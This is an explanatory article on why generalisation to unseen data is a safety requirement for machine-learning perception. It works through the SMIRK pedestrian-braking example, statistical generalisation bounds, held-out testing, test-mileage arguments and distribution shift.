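# Generalisation to unseen data as a safety requirement for machine-learning perception

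## What does it mean for a perception model to generalise, and why does safety depend on it?

A perception model is a machine-learning model that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings or of a scanned object. Cars use these models to find pedestrians in camera images, and hospitals use them to mark suspected tumours in scans. Engineers build a model from examples labelled with the right answers, rather than by writing recognition rules themselves. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit those answers. Engineers then fix the parameters and run the model on new inputs, a step called inference.

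Generalisation is a model's ability to perform acceptably on inputs not used to develop it. Condurache argues in *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning* that machine-learning failure is mainly a failure to generalise, and that most of the field's other safety concerns, such as poor labels or rare events missing from the data, trace back to this failure.

### From data collection to inference

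SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. It is a convenient example to follow from start to finish because its developers published the data, the model and the safety argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system works. A radar first detects an object ahead. If the car would hit the object within four seconds, the software passes the latest camera frame to a neural network, which draws a box around any pedestrian it detects. If the network detects a pedestrian and two further checks pass, the car brakes.

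The developers started with the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system is designed for. They deliberately kept SMIRK's small, limiting it to a rural asphalt road in clear daytime weather, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They then simulated 4,928 scenarios within the ODD in which one of eight human figures crossed the road or walked along it, varying the speed, angle and distance. In another 100, a plain shape such as a cone or cube crossed instead. The simulator recorded ten frames a second and marked the pedestrian's position in each.

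The developers then divided the images by figure. Three adults went into the development data, two other adults into an internal test set, and a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker into a verification set. The developers used about 80% of the development data for training and the remaining 27,843 images for validation, which means choosing settings. The main setting was the confidence score above which the network reports a pedestrian, which they set at 0.448. Because that choice depended on the validation images, the model's error on them is no longer a fair estimate of its error elsewhere. A fair estimate needs a held-out test set, which is labelled data that played no part in training or in choosing the model. SMIRK has two such sets. The internal test set contains 139,526 images. The verification set contains 208,884, and engineers from a company that had not helped build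 the model used it for an independent check.

Once training ends and inference begins, almost every image is new. The roughly 110,000 training images amount to about three hours of footage at ten frames a second, and one more hour of driving produces another 36,000. Exact repeats practically never occur, because each frame has 360,960 pixels and one step by the pedestrian or one metre of travel by the car changes thousands of them. Real roads, clothing and weather vary far more than those in this simulator.

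### The generalisation gap and the same-distribution assumption

A model could reach zero error on its development data by storing every image together with its answer. It would be useless on the road. Two quantities therefore need separate names. Write f for the model, x for an image, y for the correct answer, and ℓ for a loss that is 1 when the model's output is wrong and 0 when it is right. With m development images, and D for the probability distribution of the images that the system meets in operation:

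- Error on the development data: Ê(f) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)
- Expected error in operation: E(f) = the mean of ℓ(f(x), y) over images drawn from D
- Generalisation gap: E(f) − Ê(f)

Developers can calculate Ê(f) exactly, but they have to estimate E(f) from the held-out test set because it averages over every image the system might receive. The estimate assumes that the test images and the operational images are independent draws from the same distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the closed-world assumption and note that system developers often make it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes it in its definition of generalisation capability, which covers performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data. Statistical theory addresses how tight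 the estimate is for a given number of test images.

The assumption that data are independent and identically distributed can fail on either count. Independence fails when developers randomly split the frames of one video between training and test sets. Frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a model can score well on the test by memorising its training frames. Borg and colleagues avoided this problem in validation by keeping all frames of a sequence on the same side of the split.

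It is hard to ensure that a perception model will only encounter images from the same distribution as its training data. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020) found that leading pedestrian detectors did well when trained and tested on the same data set, but poorly when tested on images from another. A follow-up, *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), pointed to the lack of variety in the backgrounds and viewpoints of driving data sets. Testing on a held-out tenth of such a data set does not reveal the problem, because the held-out images have the same backgrounds and viewpoints.

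SMIRK's results include a small example of this. The detector missed 0.14% of pedestrians on the internal test set and 2.1% on the verification set. Of the 4,255 verification misses, 4,126 were of the child, who appeared in neither of the earlier sets. Nearly all the misses were more than 80 m away, beyond the range the requirements cover, so the model still passed. A distant child also fills very few pixels, so size may explain the misses as much as novelty does. Even so, the internal test result, though sound for adults, did not show how often the detector would miss children.

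### Four kinds of new input

Engineers and regulators use "generalisation" in different ways, often to mean any success on unfamiliar inputs. This section distinguishes four situations because good results in one do not carry over to the others.

**A new input from the same distribution.** An adult whom the camera has never recorded crosses the road 43 m ahead on a clear day. The road resembles those in the development data, and such crossings are about as common as in that data. Handling such new inputs correctly is generalisation in the strict sense, and a held-out test measures it.

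**Distribution shift** is a change in the conditions or in how often they occur. One in eight of SMIRK's figures is a child. If the car drove mostly past a village school, the share might be one in two. Every image could still look ordinary, but the average error would rise because the model does worse on children than on adults.

The same adult crosses at 43 m, but a worn camera mounting vibrates and blurs the frame. Robustness is the ability to keep performing acceptably when inputs are disturbed like this, or are otherwise adverse or abnormal. EASA uses the term more broadly, for performance under all foreseeable conditions, and treats generalisation as one part of it.

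An input can be outside the operational design domain (ODD) even if it looks ordinary. SMIRK's ODD allows at most one pedestrian, so a sharp image of two ordinary-looking adults crossing together in bright sunshine falls outside it. SMIRK's developers offer no evidence that it handles two pedestrians, and Hodge and colleagues say that nobody can assume safety guarantees hold outside the ODD.

These situations can coincide. A detector trained on daytime images faces a distribution shift when it is used at night. For SMIRK, night is also outside the ODD, so the remedy is to avoid using it at night. If a car's ODD includes night driving, the developer has to make the detector work on night images.

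Hodge and colleagues illustrate this distinction with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for the European market. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD, but the model may not have learned it. An input can therefore be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those that the development data represent, and still be one the system must handle. The rare sign is the more difficult case for safety because no restriction on the car's use will prevent the car from encountering it.

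### Why conventional software assurance does not carry over

Aircraft and car makers have long had methods for showing that software is fit for safety-critical use. Engineers write requirements, trace each one to the lines of code that implement it, and test until they have exercised all the code. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why nearly every step of this process fails for a neural network.

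One of SMIRK's requirements is that the detector shall identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. No programmer can turn that into rules over pixels, because no pattern of pixel values belongs to all pedestrians and to nothing else. A person 10 m away fills a large part of the frame, a person 80 m away fills a small patch, and coats come in every colour. Borg and colleagues instead wrote requirements for the data, which had to include images of every type of pedestrian in the ODD, at every angle, from 10 to 100 m, with some people partly out of view. The data set therefore serves partly as a specification. A condition missing from it has much the same effect as a missing requirement, except that nobody will find the omission by reading the code.

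Tracing does not work either, because no engineer can identify which of the roughly 7.5 million parameters in SMIRK's network implement "children" or "seen from behind".

In ordinary software, structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have executed, and a low figure indicates that some behaviour is untested. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test case can therefore yield 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, and the figure is almost no help in predicting how the network will treat a new image.

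Conventional methods still apply to the rest of the system. SMIRK's ordinary code has unit tests, and one of its final checks uses a hand-written rule that pedestrians do not fly. But the car can miss a pedestrian even when every line of code is correct and no part has broken. EASA concludes that assurance has to shift its focus to the data, the learning process and its verification. It says the main challenges include gaining confidence that a trained model will generalise to unseen operational data and be robust in all foreseeable conditions.

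### Why average accuracy is not safety

Even if the generalisation gap were zero and the test error exactly right, the developers would know only how often the model errs on average, not how dangerous it is.

Perception errors differ in their consequences. SMIRK's developers identified two hazards. The first is missing a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal if nothing else happens, though the driver can still brake. The second is "ghost braking", a full emergency stop for something that is not a pedestrian. They rated it slightly less severe but far harder to control, since the driver cannot counteract it. Lowering the confidence threshold generally leads to fewer missed pedestrians but more ghost braking, and both count equally in a plain total of errors. Some counted errors are not hazards. The tests score a detection as false when the predicted box overlaps too little with the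 true one, but braking is still right if the badly drawn box contains a person on a collision course.

Errors also cluster. The detector found 98% of pedestrians in the verification images overall, but only 84% of those at the edge of the frame, entering or leaving the camera's view. It missed 165 pedestrians at the edge and also 165 within 50 m, so these are probably the same people, close enough to the car that it would have little time to brake. Pedestrians at the edge make up half a percent of the images. If the detector had missed all of them, the overall detection rate would have fallen by less than half a percentage point, and the model would still have met its targets for detections within 80 m and misses within 50 m.

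Failures cluster in production cars too, although road tests measure the whole braking system and do not isolate the perception model. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that pedestrian emergency braking cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall. The institute also drove three cars at a dummy in night-time lighting. Zino's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* reports that two of them hit it in 84% and 88% of runs, and that neither slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips, which are meant to make people easier to see. The third car stopped in every run but one, and the dummy wore reflective strips in that run too, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025).

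*Pedestrian detection technologies show improvement at nighttime*, from the motoring organisation AAA, found similarly uneven performance. Cars avoided 95% of daytime collisions with a target in high-visibility clothing, but at night such clothing sometimes helped and sometimes led to a complete loss of detection. More than 75% of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen after dark, so an average over all hours gives most weight to the hours when fewer pedestrians die.

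A perception error has to pass through the rest of the system before it hurts anyone. In most automated vehicles, a tracker joins detections from successive frames into one moving object, and a planner decides how the car should respond. At 70 km/h, a car travels almost 2 m between frames at SMIRK's frame rate. One missed frame matters little, but five in a row take away nearly 10 m of braking distance. The same average miss rate can result from scattered single misses or from missing one person for an entire crossing. Borg and colleagues therefore require that, in 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector miss a pedestrian within 80 m at most once.

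Perfect detection does not guarantee that a car will avoid a collision either. In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, SMIRK braked at the first possible frame every time but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the person started 20 m ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the brakes had barely begun to slow the car before impact.

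## What can theory and testing guarantee about performance on unseen data?

A generalisation bound is a statement that, with a given probability, the generalisation gap is below a given size. A developer might show, for example, with 95% confidence that a detector's error in operation is less than two percentage points above its error on the development data. EASA writes such statements in the form

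P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the size of gap the developer will tolerate and δ is the accepted chance that the statement is wrong. In the example, ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05.

The probability reflects chance in data collection. Suppose a hundred teams each gathered fresh images from the same roads, trained a model and calculated a bound with δ = 0.05. On average, at most five would have a gap larger than their bound, perhaps because their images happened to include very few children. No team could tell whether its own bound had failed. The guarantee also assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed, and it no longer holds if the distribution changes.

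### The Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound

If engineers fixed a model before seeing any data, its error on n images would be a fair estimate of its error on unseen images. Training on those n images biases the estimate, because the algorithm picks a model that happens to fit them. The classical remedy is to bound the gap between the two errors for every model the algorithm could have picked, so that the bound holds whichever one it picks.

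Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed in 1971 how to do this for infinite families of models. Their measure of a family's complexity, now called the VC dimension d, is the largest number of inputs to which the family can attach every possible combination of yes and no labels. For example, a rule that reports a pedestrian whenever one sensor reading exceeds an adjustable threshold has d = 1, because it can label any single reading yes or no but can't label the lower of two different readings yes and the higher one no. For neural networks, d is typically at least the number of parameters, as Dziugaite and Roy (2017) note in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*.

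With n training images, the bound in the form EASA prints is

gap < √((d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

For the threshold rule, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05 give a usable gap of less than 0.036. For a network with d = 1 million, the gap is about 0.55 even with a generous n = 10 million. The logarithm of 2n/d is ln 20, or about 3.0, so the numerator is about 3 million. Dividing by 10 million gives 0.30, and the square root is 0.55. A network with 1% error on its training images might then have 56% error in operation, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question. Textbook versions of the formula keep some constants that EASA omits, and they give a gap of about 0.63.

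The bound tightens very slowly as training data is added. A gap of 0.01 requires n/d to equal 10,000 × ln(2n/d), which is roughly 120 billion images, or nearly 400 years of continuous recording at SMIRK's ten frames a second. Accepting a lower confidence makes almost no difference, because ln(1/δ) adds only 3 to a figure in the millions. SMIRK's network has far more parameters than training images, so the bound gives it no guarantee. EASA asks applicants for generalisation bounds, but acknowledges that the values for large models are often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data.

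### Networks that can memorise and still generalise

A high VC dimension does not show that a network generalises badly. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, point out that the theorem makes low complexity sufficient for a small generalisation gap, but not necessary. Large networks often have small gaps in practice, and the best-known evidence that complexity cannot explain this comes from an experiment with meaningless labels.

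In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a network with 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. With the correct labels, it classified every training image and 86% of the test images correctly. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network again with the same settings. It still fitted every training image, but its test accuracy was 9.8%, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels. Networks could also fit random labels when the researchers replaced the photographs with noise.

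The gap on CIFAR-10 rose from 14 to 90 points while the family of models, its size and the training algorithm stayed the same. A measure that depends only on those things, such as the VC dimension, has the same value in both runs, so it cannot explain why one model generalised and the other did not.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why we also cannot assume that training reaches only a small, simple part of the family. Models that simple could not have fitted the random labels, so the training error would have been high. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting) was responsible for the network's test accuracy. Removing the two techniques they tried on this network lowered test accuracy only from 89% to 86%.

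*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) argues that such measures are pessimistic because they use one complexity estimate for every possible data set. A network may memorise one data set and learn real patterns in another. A useful bound must therefore take into account the particular network that training produced.

### Tighter bounds for trained networks

PAC-Bayes bounds do this by measuring how far training had to move the parameters. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The developer first chooses a probability distribution P over the network's parameters, without looking at the training data. After training, the developer chooses a second distribution, Q, usually a cloud of settings around the trained ones. The bound covers a randomised network that draws its parameters afresh from Q for each input. In a simplified form,

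gap ≤ √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much Q differs from P. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, a divergence of 100 gives a gap of 3.4 points, and a divergence of 5,000 gives 22 points. The number of parameters does not appear. If the network still works when its parameters are shaken, Q can be a wide cloud, which tends to keep the divergence small.

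Dziugaite and Roy used this method in 2017 to obtain what they believed were the first meaningful bounds for networks with more parameters than training examples. On a two-class version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they could guarantee error rates no higher than 16–22%, while a simple held-out test gave an upper limit of about 3%.

Compression bounds start from the number of bits needed to store a model. There are at most 2ᵇ models that fit into b bits, and a guarantee that covers all of them costs

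gap ≤ √((b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

With 100,000 images, a gap of 0.05 allows a compressed network of about 720 bits, or 90 bytes. SMIRK's network takes up about 30 million bytes at the usual four bytes per parameter. Researchers get round this limit by training a network on part of the data and compressing only a small adjustment learned from the rest. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) compressed the adjustment for a CIFAR-10 network to about 30 bytes, but found that it barely improved the network, if at all. The guarantee then comes mostly from training a network on one half of the data and checking it on the other half, which is close to an ordinary held-out test.

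Their best result uses held-out data more explicitly. They trained a second network on a random subset of the images, tested it on the rest, and measured how often it disagreed with the original network on unlabelled images. The original can be wrong only where the second network is wrong or the two disagree, so the sum of those two rates is an upper bound on its error. This bound was 17.4%, while the original network's test error was 5.8%. Using a PAC-Bayes or compressed network as the second network gave bounds of 28% and 35%.

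In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of argument. They split the training images into five parts and trained a network on four of them. For each image in the fifth part, they found the training images that the network represented most similarly and took a majority vote of their labels. They then added three rates, each with a statistical margin: the vote's error rate, the rate at which the vote disagreed with the network, and the rate at which the network disagreed with one trained on all five parts. They also certified the vote on its own, using representations from DINOv2, a large vision model already trained on other data.

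| Source | Model and data | Test error | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bazinet and colleagues | ResNet-18 network, CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| Göring and colleagues | ResNet-50 network, CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Göring and colleagues | ResNet-50 network, CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| Göring and colleagues | Vote using DINOv2, ImageNet | 20.9% | 23.1% |

These are large improvements on the VC bound, but a limit of 12% is still far from what a braking system needs. The models they cover assign one label to a whole photograph, whereas a pedestrian detector has to locate people within it. Göring and colleagues warn that their guarantee does not certify robustness or overall deployment safety.

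Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report upper limits of 30–56% on the error of 30 ImageNet networks, calculated mainly from the training images. These limits are not safe to rely on. With the simplest settings, the method adds 36.65 points to every network's training error, because this amount depends only on the images. Zhang and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on random labels, and it got 4.8% of them wrong. The same formula would limit its error to about 41%, but its true error on new, randomly labelled images would be 99.9%. The theorem therefore cannot hold for every model that training might produce.

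### What a held-out test guarantees

The alternative is to fix the model and then run it on a held-out test set. Each test image is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "error" with an unknown probability p. If the model gets a fraction p̂ of n images wrong, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far p̂ is likely to be from p:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

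Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin of error is √(3.69/20,000), or about 0.0136. If the model gets 5% of the test images wrong, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its true error is between about 3.6% and 6.4%.

This formula does not depend on the model's size or how engineers trained it. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove a similar bound and stress that it holds whatever the model's capacity. A margin of one percentage point takes about 18,400 test images, whereas the VC bound needed 120 billion training images. EASA points applicants to this method for now, although it requires a large test set in addition to the training set.

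A developer with enough labelled images for a proper test set gets a better guarantee from testing on it than from the more elaborate bounds. The 23.1% limit for ImageNet in the table came from about 10,000 held-back images on which the vote's error was 20.9%. For a classifier fixed in advance, with the same error on the same number of images, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 22.1%. The more elaborate bounds are still useful for studying why networks generalise, or when labelled images are scarce.

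The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of images, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many images. It is therefore wide for small groups within a test set. A test set of 10,000 images with the same mix as SMIRK's verification set would contain about 50 pedestrians at the edge of the frame, and the margin for that group would be 19 percentage points either way.

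### The rule of three

Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for any error rate, including rates near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. When errors are rare, developers can get a much tighter limit from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of errors. Bazinet and colleagues note that no upper limit can be tighter than the exact binomial one.

The case with no failures is simple enough to do by hand. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

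p ≈ 3/n

If a system makes no errors on n independent test images, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one error with more than 95% probability. Under this "rule of three", 10,000 images without an error give an upper limit of 0.03%. The one-sided Hoeffding limit for the same result is 1.2%. One error raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and ten errors raise it to about 17/n.

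Safety targets usually concern harm per hour or per mile, and a single image covers very little driving. At ten frames a second, an error rate of 0.03% per image still allows about eleven errors an hour. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose using a model's error bound in the hazard analysis and comparing the result with a tolerable hazard rate. Engineers could then assess trained models as they do hardware, for which they routinely use failure probabilities. But Kaindl and Kramer acknowledged that the compression bounds of the time were orders of magnitude too high, and the 2026 bounds are also far too loose for rare hazards.

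### Testing for rare harm

Developers can test the whole system and count accidents instead of working out how image errors lead to them. They can then use the rule of three to calculate how much testing they need.

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before developers of self-driving cars did. A common safety target for airliners is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that an airliner meets this target would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that testing could not show that life-critical software has such a low failure rate, and Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year.

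Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a failure-free record is weak evidence by itself. If engineers start with no information about the failure rate, treating all values as equally plausible, and then see t hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is exactly one half. After a thousand failure-free hours, a system would have even odds of running for another thousand without failing, and engineers would have almost no evidence about the next million.

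The best-known calculation for cars is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND. It used the human record in the United States, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as its benchmark. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match this benchmark. That distance is 3 divided by the human death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover it.

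That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, since the relative uncertainty of a count k is roughly 1.96/√k. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock estimated that various claims about deaths and injuries would need hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before release.

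In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that the RAND paper cites neither of the 1993 papers. In the same exchange, the safety researcher Phil Koopman calls the RAND paper dated, because others have since explored the limits of its calculation.

One such limit is that the 275 million miles must all test the same system. Kaindl and Kramer describe a similar condition in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, which allows engineers to estimate failure probabilities from past use only if the software has not changed at all. A developer who retrains the perception model after 200 million miles has no statistical guarantee that the new model is as good as the old one. The miles must also be typical of future use, so years of driving in one sunny city provide little evidence about the rate in a snowy one.

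### Getting by with fewer miles

Developers also have evidence from design reviews, simulations and component tests, which Bayesian statistics can combine with the results of test driving. But few engineers can justify a complete prior probability distribution for the failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Littlewood, Strigini and others, requires them to specify only part of this distribution and makes worst-case assumptions about the rest.

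Suppose engineers are 90% confident, before any test driving, that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The least favourable belief consistent with this puts 90% of the probability at exactly a tenth of the human rate and the other 10% just above the human rate. Write p for the human rate per mile. Each mile without a death favours the safer possibility slightly, and after n miles the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are

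9 × exp(0.9·n·p)

For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19, which takes 76 million miles instead of 275 million. If the engineers are only 50% confident at the start, the odds start at 1 and the distance rises to 300 million miles, more than the rule of three requires. So the method helps only when the earlier evidence is strong. The test miles also cannot confirm that 90% was a reasonable starting point, so an overconfident team will test too little and overstate its final confidence.

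Accelerated testing also reduces the number of test miles needed. Most miles are uneventful, so engineers can stage dangerous moments far more often than they occur on the road and correct for the difference afterwards. Suppose every death happened when a child ran out between parked cars, and this situation arose once in 100,000 miles. To match the human death rate, the car could kill the child in at most about one in 900 such encounters. By the rule of three, about 2,750 staged encounters without a death would show that the car met this limit.

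The saving depends on three things that the staged tests do not provide. Engineers need to know how often the situation arises, because if it arises twice as often as they estimate, the resulting death rate is also twice what they calculated. The staged encounters must be as varied and as difficult as the real ones. The list of dangerous situations must be complete, because a situation that nobody thought of adds to the real death rate but not to the calculated one.

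Simulation makes it practical to run millions of such tests, but the guarantee then covers only the simulated world. To extend it to the road, engineers must show that the model makes the same errors on rendered images as on real ones. SMIRK's developers avoided this requirement by making no claims about performance outside their simulator.

### How the guarantee is lost in practice

In all these calculations, the sample size is the number of independent trials, which in driving data is far smaller than the number of images. This holds even when developers split the data by drive, because the test frames still resemble each other. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian a tenth of a second later, so the second frame adds little information.

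SMIRK's verification set shows how much correlation between images can widen the margin of error. If its 208,884 images were independent, the margin would be ±0.3 percentage points. But assuming the eight figures appeared equally often, the images come from only about 1,850 scenarios of about 113 frames each. When trials come in groups of m, with correlation ρ within each group, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. A correlation of 0.5 would make that factor 57, so the set would be equivalent to about 3,700 independent images and the margin would be about ±2.2 percentage points.

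The sample is even smaller for claims about detecting people, because the verification set contains only three human figures. If they were a random sample of people and the detector had handled all three perfectly, the exact binomial upper limit on its failure rate would still be 63% of people. More frames of the same three figures would not lower that limit. EASA says that in safety-related applications the test set should have no data point in common with the training and validation sets. This requirement is necessary but quite weak, since two neighbouring frames of one video are different data points. A safer practice is to count drives, places or people as the trials, depending on the claim.

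Developers also lose the guarantee if they use a test set more than once. If they test N models and keep the best, its score is partly luck. They can correct for this by replacing δ with δ/N, so that all N guarantees hold together. With 10,000 images, the margin grows from 1.4 percentage points for one model to 2.3 for a thousand and 4.0 for a trillion. Kawaguchi and colleagues use a looser formula but also find that the margin grows slowly, because it depends only on the logarithm of the number of models.

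They also state an important condition, that the list of candidates must not depend on the test images. If engineers use the test results to guide their search, N has to include every model the search could have reached, not only those they tried. A team may look at the pedestrians its model missed, collect similar images, retrain and test again. Repeating this can bring the failures on that test set down to zero, and the rule of three would then give a low but meaningless bound on the failure rate. EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a test may invalidate the test set, so the developer needs a new one. This is expensive for rare failures, because the new set must be as large as the old.

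Wrong labels set a limit that more data cannot remove. A model that is wrong about an image either disagrees with the label or agrees with a label that is itself wrong. Therefore

true error ≤ measured error + label error

If half a percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect score on ten million images still guarantees only that the true error is below about half a percent. The model could plausibly make the same mistakes as the labellers, because a dark figure at the roadside is hard for both to see. If both miss it, the test counts the miss as a correct answer. In SMIRK, the simulator provides the position of each pedestrian, but real images need human labellers or other sensors. Experts can recheck a random sample of labels, but even if they find no mistakes in 3,000, the rule of three shows only that fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

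## What happens to a performance guarantee when the data change?

A held-out test covers one mix of conditions, and a change in that mix can raise the error a long way.

Suppose a pedestrian detector gets 0.1% of images wrong in clear weather and 5% wrong in fog, and 1% of the test images show fog. Its average test error is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149%

The car then goes on sale in a coastal region where 10% of images show fog, and the average becomes

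0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% = 0.59%

The error rate is about four times as high, although every parameter is the same. A larger test would not have helped. With a million independent images, the developer could have estimated the error rate at between about 0.141% and 0.157% with 95% confidence, but only for the weather in the test set. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines a model's probability of failure as the combined frequency of the inputs it gets wrong. Those frequencies depend on where people use the model, so no model has a single failure probability.

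Separate error rates for each condition are more useful than the average. If the error rate is 0.1% without fog and 5% in fog, the overall rate is 0.1% + 4.9% × q, where q is the fraction of images that show fog. A developer who needs to stay below 0.3% then knows that fog can make up at most about 4% of images. This assumes that the error rate in fog stays at 5%, which it may not if coastal fog is thicker than the fog in the test.

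### Covariate, label and concept shift

P(x) denotes the distribution of inputs, P(y) the frequencies of the correct answers, and P(y|x) the probability of each answer given the input.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. A new camera might produce darker images, or a car might drive through more fog, but a given image still has the same correct answer. Hodge and colleagues list several causes, including worn sensors, worse weather than the designers anticipated, and a car built for American roads being exported to Britain.

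In label shift, the frequency of each class, P(y), changes, but its appearance, P(x|y), does not. Suppose a city builds cycle lanes, and the people a camera records go from 10% cyclists and 90% pedestrians to 30% cyclists and 70% pedestrians. Both groups look as they did before, but P(y|x) changes for ambiguous images. If a distant shape fits a cyclist and a pedestrian equally well, the chance that it is a cyclist rises from 10% to 30%. Hodge and colleagues also use "label shift" for the arrival of a new class, such as the first electric scooters. A new class is harder to handle because the test data contain no examples of it.

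Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so that the same input has a different correct answer. For example, a country might switch its speed signs from miles per hour to kilometres per hour but keep the red ring and black number. A sign reading 50, which used to mean about 80 km/h, would then mean 50 km/h. A model that still reports 80 would be wrong every time, and nothing in the image would show the change.

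Shifts can also come from the system itself. Human drivers usually record the development data, and they tend to slow down early for pedestrians. If an automated car brakes later, its cameras will record people closer up and more often at the edge of the frame. An update to the braking software can therefore shift the perception model's inputs even if the model is unchanged. Other road users may also change their behaviour. For example, more pedestrians may step out if they learn that automated cars always stop. Retraining can make the problem worse if the developer labels only images in which the current model detected somebody, because the images in which it missed everyone are left out of the new data.

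### A bound for a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived the best-known bound on error after a shift. Write S for the source, the setting of the development data, and T for the target, the new setting. For a model h that answers yes or no and belongs to a family H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

The first term, ε_S(h), is the model's error in the source setting, which a held-out test can estimate.

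The second term, ½d, measures how much the two settings differ, based on how often models in the family disagree with one another. Any two of these models disagree at some rate in each setting, and ½d is the largest difference between the two rates over all possible pairs. Estimating it requires no labels, because it compares models only with one another. The developer can therefore record images in the new region and estimate the term before release.

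The third term, λ, is the error of the best joint model, which is the lowest total of source and target error that any single model in the family can achieve.

The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. In the target setting, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often in the target than in the source, and in the source they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, which is the sum of h*'s source and target errors.

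The speed signs show why λ matters. The images are the same before and after the redesign, so the divergence is zero. But λ is 100% for those signs, because no single model can output both 80 and 50 for the same image. If the model had no errors on the old signs, a developer who looked only at the first two terms would wrongly expect no errors on the new ones.

Calculating λ requires labelled data from the new setting. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of it to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a model from the source. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, tightens an error limit, but the limit still includes λ. It applies to models produced by algorithms that receive labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and that may refuse to produce a model if they detect a shift. Such an algorithm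 must produce a model if the two input distributions are identical, so it would produce one for the redesigned signs.

The measurable terms are also loose in practice. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on product reviews, with clothing reviews as the target. They estimated the divergence by training a classifier to tell source reviews from target reviews. For book and DVD reviews, the estimated divergence alone was well above one half, so the bound allowed a higher error rate than random guessing would give. The estimate was also only a lower limit on the true divergence, whereas a valid bound requires an upper limit.

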